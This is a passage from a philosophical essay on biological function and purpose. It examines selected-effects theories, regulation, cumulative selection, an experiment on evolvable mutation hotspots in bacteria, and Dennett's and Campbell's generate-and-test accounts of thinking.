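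Capraru replaces value with behavioural signs of a goal. On this proposal, a trait has a purpose only if it exists because it contributed to ends that its "originators" reach despite disturbances. The originators of a heart are organisms, which adjust in order to survive and reproduce. Sticks, pebbles and individual crystals do not adjust to anything.

The proposal also covers a case of Philip Kitcher's in which a trait seems to keep its purpose without recent selection. Selection once gave some moths a wing pattern that hides them. Lately a few moths with even better patterns have appeared, but insecticide happened to kill them all. The old pattern has survived by luck, yet it still seems to be for camouflage. (Godfrey-Smith, who requires recent selection, has accepted that many such claims about function may be false.) However, the crystals may still qualify as having a purpose. Capraru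 is willing to count evolution itself as an originator for very simple organisms, because if we removed the best-adapted plants from a dry region, adaptation would slow down and then get back on track. If we removed the fastest-multiplying crystals, others might well take their place in the same way.

Finally, one can accept the result. Millikan distinguishes her project from the analysis of how people use the word "function", and Garson compares it to the statement that water is H2O. A theoretical definition can overrule some ordinary judgements, so unease about crystals doesn't refute it. The philosopher Tim Lewens goes further, arguing that the reasons for thinking that natural selection creates functions also apply when currents sort pebbles, carrying small ones to one end of a beach and leaving large ones elsewhere. He concludes that it is a waste of time to look for a principled line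 between genuine functions and "as-if" ones, and that we should think less of functions generally.

It would be fairly easy to accept that evolving crystals have functions, since they are already much like simple living things. It is harder to accept that pebbles do, because malfunction means little for a pebble. If a hard pebble splits in a frost, it has stopped doing what kept it on the beach, but calling this a malfunction adds nothing to saying that it split.

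### Regulation as selection

González de Prado and Saborido propose that organisms contain their own selectors. They treat selection as differential reinforcement, in which a process promotes, repeats or retains items with certain features and inhibits the rest. A gardener who spares flowers and cuts weeds is selecting in this sense. They argue that an organism's self-regulating mechanisms also select in this sense, and that anyone who accepts a selected-effects theory should therefore accept regulation as a source of purpose.

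Their example of the bacterium *E. coli* fits this description well. The bacterium either swims straight or tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It keeps swimming straight while the concentration of nutrients rises, and a group of proteins makes it tumble when the concentration falls. The tumbling thus generates directions, and the proteins cut short the ones that lead away from food. Swims toward food continue because of where they lead, so on this theory reaching food is their purpose.

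Blood sugar is a less convincing case. When the level rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat cells take up more sugar. When the level drops, the pancreas releases glucagon, which raises it. But there are no rival sugar levels to select from. González de Prado and Saborido answer that selection doesn't need rivals. Suppose an award goes to whoever passes an exam, and only one candidate enters. The exam still selects, because the candidate wouldn't get the award without passing.

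The point about the exam seems right. But an examiner waits for a finished performance and accepts or rejects it, while insulin alters a process still under way. That makes the pancreas a controller, and if we call every controller a selector, we lose a useful distinction. The argument about the bacterium doesn't depend on counting controllers as selectors, since the bacterium's random directions are real candidates.

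González de Prado and Saborido answer the counterexamples by saying that regulation requires a specialised subsystem, which belongs to the organism and adjusts what its other parts do. A marble in a bowl has no such subsystem, and neither do crystals or pebbles. This requirement excludes the crystals from regulation but not from natural selection, which, as they point out themselves, usually has no specialised selector either. If the crystals have no purposes because they lack a specialised selector, then natural selection can't give the heart its purpose. Their argument is explicitly conditional, so someone who rejects selected-effects theories because of the crystals can reject its premise.

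Regulation and evolution can also give different purposes to the same behaviour. Suppose a bacterium's receptors respond to a new, useless substance as if it were food. By the standard of regulation, the purpose of its swimming is to reach the substance, even though no ancestor benefited from doing so. This purpose is more useful for predicting where the bacterium will go. But a regulator provides no standard for judging itself, so it can count as faulty only by the standard of a second regulator that controls it, or by that of natural selection.

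### What a filter gives a program's outputs

Suppose a program draws random shapes for a wire antenna. A one-pass filter simulates each shape and saves those that would pick up a certain radio signal well. Whether a saved shape is *for* picking up the signal depends on the theory of purpose.

On Wright's analysis, whether the shape has a function depends on what "being there" means. The shape is among the saved files because it did well in the simulation, but doing well isn't a consequence of being among them. It is how the shape got there, like the oxygen's combining with haemoglobin. If an engineer then builds the antenna and it picks up the signal, both of Wright's clauses hold. The antenna exists because its shape receives well, and it receives the signal as a result of existing. So the shape gets a function from the filter and the later use together, not from the filter alone.

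On Millikan's and Neander's theories of inherited traits, the antenna shape has no function of its own, because it has no ancestors. But it could derive a function from whatever produced it. A chameleon may turn a shade of green that no chameleon has shown before, and Millikan holds that the colour still has the function of hiding the animal. The colour derives this function from the mechanism that produced it, which selection favoured because it hides chameleons. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses the objection that Millikan's theory cannot otherwise give functions to new traits. An antenna shape could likewise derive its function from the engineer's purpose in running the program. But a rejected shape comes from the same program, so it would seem to have the same derived function and merely perform it badly. The filter would then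 separate successes from failures without giving a purpose to either. Neander's theory could give the selected shape a function more directly, because she counts an agent's deliberate design as a form of selection. Capraru objects that designers often consider no alternatives, but this program generates many.

Garson proposed his theory for biology and doesn't claim that it covers artefacts. If we apply it to the antenna anyway, whether a saved shape has a function depends on how the checker works. With a fixed pass mark, each shape passes or fails regardless of the others, like the pebbles, and the saved shapes have no function. If the checker saves only the best of the batch, one shape's success means failure for all the rest, as with the nerve endings, and the saved shape has a function. The same shape from the same batch could therefore have a function under one checker and none under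 the other. It is odd for a shape's purpose to depend on this difference, which counts against the population condition, at least outside biology.

The award exam suggests that González de Prado and Saborido would accept a pass mark. The checker is an identifiable selector, and some shapes fail by its standard. But the shapes that pass succeed only in their thin sense, and so would shapes that a checker saved for having an odd number of bends, which is of no use to anyone. Their account of regulation doesn't apply, because the checker isn't part of a self-maintaining organism. On Bedau's view, the good antenna can have a purpose because reception is good for the engineer, but the shape with an odd number of bends has none.

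Under any of these theories, the filter doesn't give a purpose to the program that draws the shapes. The filter saves some shapes and deletes others, but it never selects between drawing programs.

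## Can selection make the generator itself directed?

Filtering antenna shapes left the drawing program unchanged. In Dawkins's program, each generation of copies starts from the last winner, so selection affects what the generator produces next. Whether this directs the generator depends partly on what selection can explain, which philosophers have disputed since the 1980s.

### The children who can read

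In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains why the room is full of readers, but not why any particular child can read. Each child can read because somebody taught them, and they could still read if the school had turned them away. Sober thought natural selection works like the rule. According to Martínez and Moya's *Selection and Multi-Level Causation* (2011), he held that it explains how common traits are in a population but not "why particular individuals have the traits they have".

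This seems right for a one-pass filter. The filter on the four-step walks explains why every surviving walk ends at +2, but not why the last toss of a particular walk came up heads, since the coin landed before the filter was applied.

Neander objected that Sober had turned natural selection into a sieve. Evolution selects repeatedly, and each round changes which variants are likely to arise in the next. Dawkins's program shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that when the program copies a string, each character has a 5 per cent chance of changing, with the other 26 characters equally likely to replace it. A parent with 27 of its 28 characters right then produces a perfect copy about once in 2,100 attempts. A parent with none right does so about once in 10^76. Both parents have the same error rate, but only selection makes the first kind of parent available.

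Sober's defenders can accept all of this. Birch (2012) points out in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* that they agree that selection can explain why a type of trait arises in a population. They deny only that it explains why a particular individual has the trait.

In his main answer to Neander, from 1995, Sober imagined organisms that have one parent each. One organism has trait G and leaves two offspring, while another has trait B and leaves none. Selection for G explains why the first organism reproduced. But if selection had favoured B, the two offspring would either not have existed or still have had G. Since they wouldn't have had B in either case, Sober concluded that selection doesn't explain why they have G rather than B. Similarly, a diner's taste for sweets explains why he has a dessert in front of him, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

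The claim is only about why the very same individual has one trait rather than another, and *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* argues that the objections of a prominent critic, Bence Nanay, don't address it. The argument for the claim also needs a premise that the philosopher Joel Pust made explicit, that an organism could not have had a different parent. It is hard to see what would make this premise true or false for strings in a computer.

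Birch grants the premise but attacks the test that Sober uses. Under that test, a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if changing the cause would have produced the other. The test fails when two obstacles are present at once. If leaves block the railway line in London and the drivers are on strike in Paris, both help to explain why a traveller never reached Paris, but removing only one would not have got him there. In a similar case from Birch, a moth is dark because its parents passed on a gene for dark colouring. Suppose that selection against pale moths is so strong that pale parents would have died before breeding. If the parents had been pale, this moth would not have existed, so the test absurdly implies that the parents' genes don't explain its colour.

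Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we find the most plausible story in which the other happens and list what had to be different. In the most plausible story in which a bat has feathers instead of fur, selection acted differently on its ancestors, because otherwise the half-feathered intermediates would have died out. So past selection helps explain why the bat has fur rather than feathers.

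The procedure also separates the one-pass filter from cumulative selection. In the most plausible story in which Sam can't read, nobody taught him and the school's admission rule is the same, so the rule doesn't help to explain why he can read. In the most plausible story in which Dawkins's winning string has the letters of a line from *Macbeth*, Dawkins typed in a different target, so the target does help to explain the string's letters. Both results depend on judgements about which story is most plausible, and Birch's own conclusion assumes that Strevens's account is roughly right.

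Neander's point about likelihood matters more here than the dispute over individuals. "The generator" can mean the copying mechanism alone or the mechanism together with the stock it copies. Cumulative selection always changes the stock, which makes good candidates more likely. But the stock reflects only past selection. If Dawkins had changed the target in generation 40, the next copies would still have resembled the line selected for the old target.

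### Whether evolution has a goal

Mayr denies that evolution has a goal because he thinks a goal-directed process requires a program, so his argument won't persuade anyone who rejects that requirement. Okasha also rejects the idea of a goal-directed evolutionary process, which he thinks Darwinism rules out, but he thinks Darwinism is compatible with goal-directed organisms. These views are consistent because a process can lack a property that its products have.

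Judged by its behaviour alone, a population does show a kind of persistence. In Capraru's example of the dry region, adaptation recovers after someone removes the best-adapted plants. But if the climate turns wet, the population begins to change in another direction. It tends toward whatever reproduces best under current conditions, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of whichever bowl it is in. This may count as goal-directedness if the definition is loose enough to include the marble, but it does not support the idea that evolution was heading for eyes or human beings.

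Okasha's discussion of organisms suggests a further difficulty. Biologists often describe organisms as if they were agents pursuing survival and reproduction. They say, for example, that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha regards this "wanting" as a metaphor for the behaviour's function, since a bee's nervous system is too simple for such a wish. But he thinks the metaphor is useful when the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal.

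Sometimes this unity partly breaks down. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome that disrupts the production of sperm with a Y chromosome, so they make far fewer viable sperm. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, although it harms the fly. In another of Okasha's examples, a liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass each evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This behaviour serves the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, while the ant's other behaviour serves the ant's survival.

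Most organisms have mechanisms that suppress conflicts among their genes, so such breakdowns are exceptions. Evolution as a whole has no comparable unity. Natural selection produced both the fluke's control over the ant and the foraging that this control interrupts, so if evolution were an agent, it would be working for both sides. Saying that evolution seeks reproduction in general amounts to saying that whatever reproduces more becomes more common.

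### Bacteria that mutate where it helps

Selection can also change the copying mechanism itself. Mutation rates depend on enzymes and DNA sequences, which vary and are inherited. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (*Science*, 2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey asked whether selection could make mutations more likely to be useful.

The experiment used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, grown in still liquid in small glass vessels. One type of cell produces a lot of cellulose and forms a mat at the surface, while the other produces none. Each type creates conditions that favour the other. The mat gives mutants that don't form mats a place to live. Those mutants use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours new mutants that can form a mat at the surface.

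The researchers ran four groups of eight lineages, starting each lineage in a vessel with one mat-forming strain. After six days, they spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of non-formers. If they found any, they used one colony to start a fresh vessel, waited three days and looked for mat-formers. They then used a mat-forming colony to start the cycle again. Since each new vessel started from a single colony, the required type had to arise again by mutation each time. If a lineage failed to produce it, that lineage went extinct and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

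Selection therefore operated at two levels. Within a vessel it favoured cells that grew well at the time, and between vessels it favoured lineages whose cells could produce the next type.

In two groups, the successful lineages had lost the use of a DNA-repair gene, and their mutation rates were about 300 and 350 times higher across the genome. These higher rates produce more mutations of every kind, including harmful ones. A third group died out at the 48th switch.

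The fourth group evolved a more specific solution. Over the three-year experiment, the researchers identified more than 500 mutations across 84 genes in this group. Increasingly, the mutations fell in a single regulatory gene, *pflu0185*, which eventually accounted for 59 per cent of the switches. Most of these switches came from gaining or losing copies of a sequence of seven DNA letters, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene.

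A cell reads a gene three letters at a time. A second copy of the seven letters shifts the reading of everything after it, so the cell can't make a working protein. Without it, a signalling molecule builds up and turns on cellulose production, and the cell becomes a mat-former. Losing the extra copy reverses the change. Gaining two more copies also reverses it, because the total of 21 extra letters is a multiple of three. Repeated sequences are prone to gaining or losing copies because the two strands of DNA can separate and pair up again one repeat out of place. This happens more often when there are more repeats.

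The rate of these errors in the gene rose in stages. It had already tripled before the successful lineages had an extra copy of the sequence, because earlier mutations had made the gene more active, and active genes tend to mutate more. A second copy raised the rate another 150-fold. With six copies, it was more than 10,000 times the original rate, although the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome had not risen. As switches through the repeat became common, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent per switch.

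In this experiment, each mutation that made the gene more active also produced the type of cell that selection favoured at the time. Its effect on later mutations was a side effect until selection among lineages began to favour it. This order of events answers a common objection to the evolution of evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation. The objection is that a mutation that only helps future evolution brings no benefit now, so chance may eliminate it before it becomes useful.

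A second experiment tested the repeat under harsher conditions. The researchers started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, made the populations thirty times smaller and required a switch every day. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed the next day. The lineages that lasted had made the first switch by adding copies. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had sixteen.

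### Foresight or a record of the past?

*Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, claims that the experiment's results challenge the view that evolution operates without foresight. Rainey is more careful in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* and refers to "what appears to be 'foresight'". The *Science* paper calls natural selection a blind process and attributes the apparent foresight to a history of repeated encounters with the same conditions.

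The paper's description is the accurate one. As far as the experiment shows, the mutation rate depends on the number of repeats and the activity of the gene, not on whether a switch would be useful. A high rate is useful where switches are often needed, but it doesn't predict when one will be needed. In a fresh vessel, a mat-former can produce non-formers before there is a mat for them to live in. If the researchers had required drug resistance instead, the repeat would have kept switching cellulose production on and off.

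The repeat had one benefit beyond switching. Among switches from mat-former to non-former, 21 per cent of those caused by the repeat came with additional mutations, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Some of these mutations improved growth in tests. Switches caused by the repeat probably came with more mutations because cells that switch early have more time to acquire further improvements before the next transfer. This also makes adaptation faster under new conditions, without requiring any information about what those conditions will be.

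Selection has no foresight, but here it has done more than move the stock closer to a target. On a selected-effects theory, the repeat now has the function of producing the alternative type of cell, because lineages with more repeats survived by producing it. So a generator can acquire the function of producing useful candidates, but it doesn't follow that the generator has a goal. When some lineages lost the use of *pflu0185* through a different mutation that they could not reverse, the repeat did nothing to compensate, and they went extinct.

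Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their regime was contrived and that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature, but they expect something similar in bacteria that cause disease. An infection can begin with very few cells, which must repeatedly produce new variants to escape the immune system, and such bacteria often have many highly mutable repeats. ESPCI Paris' *When Evolution Learns to Evolve* refers to a commentary in *Science* that attributes the result to "a multilevel population architecture", which also emphasizes how lineages are arranged.

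A high local mutation rate doesn't by itself show that selection favoured it. In March 2025 the German science news service idw reported another study from Rainey's group, which found mutations near the start of a different gene, *rpoS*, at about 5,000 times the expected rate. Suppressing the gene's activity reduced the rate by a factor of 60. Gene activity alone can evidently make a site mutate very often, so showing that a hotspot is an adaptation also requires evidence about its history. Barnett and colleagues have such evidence for their repeat, though they still describe the general idea that mutation can become biased toward useful outcomes as controversial. Their experiment supports the claim that mutations concentrate where changes were useful before, but not the stronger claim that a particular mutation becomes more likely because the organism needs it now.

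### An internal estimate of fitness

A generator might also adjust its output according to how well things are going. In *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?*, van Hateren (2014) argues that such adjustment can turn an apparent goal into a genuine one.

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that physicists use to think about heat and information. In one version, the demon sees which half of a cylinder a single gas molecule is in and attaches a weight so that the molecule's pressure lifts it. Van Hateren points out that the demon could also attach the weight to the wrong side and waste the energy. If the demon is a machine, its designer's goal determines which side it chooses, but if it is supposed to act on its own behalf, its goal must come from somewhere else.

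His answer is evolution. Suppose that the demons can reproduce only after lifting the weight, and that their offspring differ slightly from them. Let n be the number of demons of one type, f their fitness (roughly, the average number of offspring in a lifetime) and τ a typical lifetime. Without mutation, the population changes according to this equation:

rate of change of n = n × (f − 1) ÷ τ

A type becomes more common if f is above 1 and rarer if f is below 1. Mutation then spreads the offspring over neighbouring types, and λ sets how widely. If λ is fixed, the model describes ordinary natural selection. The demons tend to have high fitness, but van Hateren calls this an "as if" goal, no different from the tendency of an excited physical system to fall to a lower energy.

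He then gives each demon an internal estimate of its own fitness, f̂. When f̂ is high, λ is small, so the offspring closely resemble their parent, and when f̂ is low, λ is large, so they vary more.

A small calculation shows why this can help. Suppose the types lie along a line, one point on the line is currently best, and offspring are normally distributed around their parent with standard deviation λ.

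| Parent's distance from the best type | Offspring within 1 unit of the best type, λ = 1 | Offspring within 1 unit of the best type, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 8% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10^19 | 5% |

A parent does better with small changes if it is well placed and with large ones if it is badly placed. Van Hateren accepts that most widely scattered offspring will still fail, but the few that succeed can multiply quickly. The scheme also needs conditions that change slowly, so that what works for the parent will probably work for similar offspring. He reports simulations in which populations with an adjustable λ outcompete those with a fixed one. The estimate itself can evolve, and demons with more accurate estimates tend to leave more descendants.

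*E. coli* adjusts in a similar way when it tumbles, but in van Hateren's model the adjustment happens over generations. The line of descent responds to a setback by changing how it generates candidates, so it has a better claim to be goal-directed, in the behavioural sense, than a line with a fixed mutation rate.

Van Hateren goes further, arguing that the estimate is an internal, evolving variable that drives the search. The weakest step in his argument is the conclusion that a high estimate is therefore a "genuine goal of the demon and its line of descent".

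A process can vary more in some circumstances than in others without having a genuine goal. Sand on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate is still, because grains anywhere else keep getting thrown about, but the sand isn't seeking stillness. The demons differ from the sand because they contain a variable that represents their fitness and can be inaccurate. The argument therefore depends on why this variable counts as an estimate of fitness, and van Hateren's model assumes that it is a good one.

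It is also unclear which goal the demon has. If its goal is a high estimate, a demon whose estimate is stuck at the maximum has fully achieved it, even if it is about to die without offspring. If its goal is high fitness, that is the same goal van Hateren called "as if" when λ was fixed. He can reply that selection eliminates lines with badly inaccurate estimates, but this is ordinary natural selection again. It explains why the estimates are usually accurate, but not why the demon would seek a high one.

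The argument is more convincing with a selected-effects account of the estimate. The estimate would have the function of tracking fitness, because earlier estimates that did so helped their lineages survive. The demon would use the estimate to control variation, and a stuck estimate would be a malfunction. This brings the demon closer to having a goal, though the goal would belong more naturally to the lineage than to the individual, because a failing demon has more varied offspring but doesn't improve itself.

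Even then, λ affects how far the offspring land from their parent, not their direction. In the example above, half the offspring of the badly placed parent land even further from the best type. The guided generator for the coin walk could favour a step up or a step down, but the demon can only make its random steps larger or smaller. Van Hateren himself says the mechanism involves no true foresight.

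He suggests that all living cells probably have some such mechanism, and cites a review of processes that increase mutation under stress. These processes fit the model if selection favoured the increase because it helped lines of descent to recover. But a starving cell might make more errors simply because it lacks the energy for accurate copying and repair. The higher mutation rate would then be damage, even if it occasionally produced something useful.

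The bacteria's repeat favours a particular useful change whether or not that change is needed. The demons' estimate increases variation when a line is doing badly, but it doesn't favour any particular change. A more fully directed generator would have to use information about its present situation to favour the candidates most likely to succeed.

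## Is purposeful thinking itself generate-and-test?

People seem to be directed generators of this kind. Someone who has lost her keys looks in her coat before the oven because she knows something about where keys end up. Thinking like this is the clearest example of purpose we have. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that it is the same kind of process as tossing coins and keeping the lucky walks, though it doesn't look much like it. If they are right, anyone who thinks that selection among blind candidates can't produce purpose must conclude either that people have no purposes or that human purposes have no natural explanation.

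### Explaining intelligence without assuming it

The poet Paul Valéry remarked that "it takes two to invent anything", meaning two parts of a single inventor, one that makes up combinations and one that chooses among them. The philosopher Dennett (1975) opens *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* with this remark and asks what kind of truth it could be. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had said much the same about all human problem-solving, as if he had learned it by observing people. In the version of the essay collected in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett argues that we can know this without observing people, because it follows from what an explanation of intelligence has to do.

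Economists can assume that people want things and have some idea how to get them. Psychologists can't start from that assumption, because they have to explain how such creatures come to exist. A theory that credits our intelligence to a clever little man in the brain leaves his intelligence unexplained, and a theory that credits it to an intelligent creator has the same problem.

Natural selection meets this requirement. It explains well-designed wings by variants that arise without regard to flying and a sorting process that involves no understanding. The "law of effect", which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in 1905, explains learning in a similar way, holding that actions that lead to reward tend to recur. An animal tries more or less arbitrary actions, and those that happen to bring food become more frequent.

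The argument works by elimination. If purposes are part of nature, something without purposes must have produced them, and variation with selection is the only process we know of that could have. Therefore, if selection among blindly generated candidates can't yield purpose, nothing natural can. Dennett allows that other theories might explain purpose without presupposing it, but says Darwin's is the only one anybody has found.

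### Moving the test inside the organism

Behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning thoughts, relied heavily on the law of effect, and it explained too little. In an example Dennett borrows from B. F. Skinner, a man who has never been robbed hands over his wallet at gunpoint, although he has never been rewarded for doing this. Apologising may have worked when people threatened him in the past, but he doesn't apologise to the robber. The behaviourist has to suppose that some relevantly similar action once brought a reward, and the only evidence for this is that the theory requires it.

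Dennett's solution is to keep the principle but let it operate inside the organism. He imagines creatures appearing in stages.

- A spider that builds its web by instinct has no choices to make. Natural selection has done all the selecting, over many generations.
- In a more flexible creature, certain internal events make whatever the creature has just done more likely to happen again. Eating normally sets off such an event. Mutants in which the wrong things set them off die out. The survivors can learn by trial and error, but only by actually performing each action, which is slow and sometimes fatal.
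- Some of these creatures then acquire what Dennett calls an inner environment, a part of the brain that reacts to a possible action before the body performs it and makes the action more or less likely. In many mutants this reaction is useless or harmful. In a few it tends to favour actions that would have worked, and those few do better than their rivals.

In the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, an inner environment "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The inner environment can also change through learning, so the creature gets better at judging actions as well as performing them.

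None of the stages requires intelligence. The inner environment only has to react to physical features of events in the brain. But those features must be reliably linked to what the events would make the body do, or sorting by them would be no better than chance.

Dennett thinks artificial intelligence supports his case, because its programmers often divide a problem-solver into a generator and a tester. They also show how to get rid of the clever little man. A programmer splits a hard job, such as understanding a question, into easier ones until each is simple enough for a machine, no harder than picking the larger of two numbers.

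### What "blind" means

The psychologist Donald Campbell named the general process "blind variation and selective retention" in 1960. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he applied it to everything that produces knowledge, from genetic mutation to scientific theories. At the lowest level, trials arise without foreknowledge of their results, and the process eliminates the bad ones and keeps the good.

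*The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) defines blindness by how much a creator knows in advance about an idea's usefulness. This knowledge, v, runs from 0 for complete ignorance to 1 for certainty, and an idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. According to the article, even Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's most prominent advocate, confused blindness with randomness for years, although Campbell never required trials to be random.

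Suppose a caretaker has ten unlabelled keys and tries them in order around the ring. His trials are blind, though not random, because the order has nothing to do with which key fits. If he draws keys from a bag and is more likely to draw the big ones, the trials are random but not equally probable, and they are still blind. If he notices the maker's name on the lock and starts with keys by the same maker, his trials are partly sighted.

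A blind trial can still be a brilliant one. The article combines the two ideas in a formula for how creative an idea is, from the point of view of the person who has it:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability of producing the idea and u is its usefulness, both between 0 and 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. A mathematician's use of the standard formula to solve a quadratic equation scores zero, because she thinks of the method at once and knows it will work. Because the definition includes the factor (1 − v), it makes every creative idea at least partly blind. Someone who thinks an expert can be creative while knowing exactly what will work has no reason to accept the definition.

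Mechanical generators such as coins have no knowledge, so it is better to ask whether information about a candidate's prospects affects which candidates appear. In the four-step walk, the fair coin was blind because no such information affected its flips, whereas the guided coin was influenced by it at every step.

### Rejecting a route without walking it

Campbell uses the term "vicarious selector" for stored knowledge used to test a trial before it is tried in the world, because this selector stands in for another. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, explain that organisms need such selectors because they can't adjust their behaviour in response to their own deaths. They have to respond instead to something that usually indicates how well they are doing, such as pain.

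Suppose a walker wants to reach a village across a river before dark. She first thinks of crossing at the ford, which is the quickest route. She pictures herself there and remembers that the water came up to her waist after heavy rain last spring, and that it has rained all week. So she gives up the ford and thinks of the footbridge, which is further away. She can think of nothing against it, so she sets off.

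The ford and the footbridge are candidates, and her memory is the selector. Last spring the river was the selector, and she had to wade in to find out that the ford was impassable. This time she can rule it out from memory in a few seconds, without entering the water.

But the memory may no longer match the river. If somebody has put in stepping stones since the spring, she rejects a good route and doesn't find out, because she never goes there. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because if the footbridge has collapsed, she finds out when she arrives. A vicarious selector therefore saves her the effort of some actual trials, but it also preserves some of its own errors.

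A selector can itself be a candidate for another selector. If her memories of the ford keep misleading her, she may start to rely on the published water level instead. She is then choosing between methods of judging routes, based on how well each method has worked. Campbell thought that selectors form a nested hierarchy of this kind, in which each level can be selected by the one above.

### Where the guidance comes from

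The walker never considered walking in circles or digging a tunnel. Her ideas were sensible before she tested any of them. Critics of Campbell's theory have long objected that human trials are guided in this way, and Campbell answered that earlier selection produced the guidance.

Bickhard and Campbell give a general argument for this. If a process meets some standard without selection, it does so either by luck or because something guided it beforehand. That guidance must itself have come from luck or from earlier selection. Luck may explain one success but hardly ever a regular pattern of them, so regular success must depend on selection at some point.

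Dennett argues the same way. He agrees with Simon that generate-and-test is feeble unless the generator mostly proposes plausible candidates, but he attributes that plausibility to natural selection if it is innate and to some kind of learning if it is not. *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001) applies this argument to Picasso's boast, "I do not seek, I find." Dennett doubts the boast, having seen dozens of Picasso's variations on a single theme. But even if Picasso did go straight to the right line, Dennett would attribute this to earlier searching, by Picasso or by others whose results Picasso inherited.

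Dennett also imagines a Dr Frankenstein who builds a creature that sits up and writes a play. If the creature's memory held the whole text from the start, Frankenstein is the author. But if Frankenstein gave it only invented memories and a desire to write, and it tried out and discarded scenes itself, most of the composing took place in the creature. The play could be the same in either case, so, as with the coin walks, the finished product doesn't show where the selection happened.

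This answer preserves the claim that guidance originates in selection, but it largely gives up the claim that present thinking generates candidates blindly. If a walker only ever thinks of good routes, she isn't a blind generator now, even if blind processes gave her that ability. The claim about origins also rests partly on faith in the theory, because nobody has traced every case. *The Principle of Blind Variation* concedes that people don't normally tackle practical problems at random, but postulates that all their guidance comes from earlier trial and error.

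Guided generators count against another of Valéry's claims, that genius lies much more in choosing than in combining. Dennett points out that some people rarely have a bad idea, so their editors have little to do but agree. Others produce many ideas, good and bad, and need strict editors. How much generating and choosing each contribute varies from case to case.

### Learning without rival candidates

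Dennett offers an argument, which he admits is sketchy, that all genuine learning involves selection, though some learning may not. When a system learns, it ends up with a new design, and the information that distinguishes this design from all the others must come from somewhere. If it all comes from outside, as when a programmer rewrites the system, the system hasn't learned anything by itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the real design work happened earlier. That leaves cases where the old design and some arbitrary contribution together determine the result. Dennett concludes that for the new design to be better than chance would make it, the old one must be able to select among contributions by rejecting bad ones.

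The last step doesn't follow, because a system can use an arbitrary contribution without accepting or rejecting it. For example, a program that keeps a running average of daily rainfall has no control over the readings it receives, and each one shifts its estimate slightly. The estimate tends to improve without the program generating rival estimates and discarding the worse ones.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, finds a similar process in animals. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food and began to respond to it as they did to food. Very simple wiring could do this. Suppose one nerve cell fires at food, another fires at the bell, and both connect to a third cell that sets off the response. At first only the food cell can make the third cell fire. If bell and food keep occurring together, the bell cell is active whenever the third cell fires, and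 the connection between them strengthens until the bell cell can make the third cell fire by itself. The dog hasn't tried out any actions, and nothing in it has compared their results. An older term for such learning is "instructive", as opposed to selective, because the pattern in the world shapes the connection directly.

Learning by association is very common. Even the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, can do it. In the survey that Godfrey-Smith uses, learning from the consequences of one's actions appears in fewer groups of animals, all of which can also learn by association. He warns that experimenters may have missed some cases and that the two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. But if the survey is roughly right, natural selection produced learning by association first, and that kind of learning is not itself a selection process.

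If a defender of the single pattern counts the bell's connection as selected because other connections might have strengthened instead, then nearly any process with several possible outcomes would be selection, and controllers such as the pancreas would count as selectors again.

An animal that learned only by association could discover that food arrives when a lever goes down, but that wouldn't make it press the lever. To learn a new means to an end, it needs the consequences of its actions to affect what it does later. Trial and error is a much better candidate for this kind of learning, though blind trial and error may not be the only way. An animal might see the wind shake fruit from a branch and realise that it could shake the branch itself. In an experiment with a similar structure, two-year-old children worked out the new action, but New Caledonian crows did not. Godfrey-Smith leaves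 open whether this sort of causal understanding depends on internal trials.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett is sometimes too quick to conclude that an organism tests actions internally. In some later discussions, Dennett counts an animal as testing hypotheses internally if it uses any information about its surroundings to filter which actions it tries. But learning by association can provide such a filter. For Godfrey-Smith, the process is selective only if something inside the animal assesses what an action would lead to. The walker meets this condition because she imagined arriving at the ford and what would happen there. If she avoided the ford just as reliably because rivers made her uneasy, she would not meet the condition.

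Godfrey-Smith still agrees with Dennett that selection has "a kind of overall primacy", since natural selection also produced the capacity for instruction. They disagree about whether everything natural selection produced works in the same way.

### The regress of selectors

A selector needs a standard, and the walker's standard is getting to the village before dark. Her purpose seems to have existed before any selecting began. If we explain her standard by another selector, that selector also needs a standard, and so on.

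How a selector works and where its standard came from are separate questions, and neither leads to an infinite regress. A selector ultimately works through operations like comparing two numbers, which require no purpose. Its standard ultimately came from natural selection, which needs no standard of its own. Creatures whose inner environments favoured bad actions left fewer descendants, without anything having to judge them failures.

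However, natural selection never favoured reaching this particular village. Presumably it favoured a capacity to make plans and a tendency to find some outcomes attractive, and the rest came from her own life. Wright's plankton keep the light constant but benefit in some other way, which shows that what a creature pursues can differ from the benefit that explains the pursuit. So the regress does stop at natural selection, but much of the psychology between that and her purpose remains to be explained.

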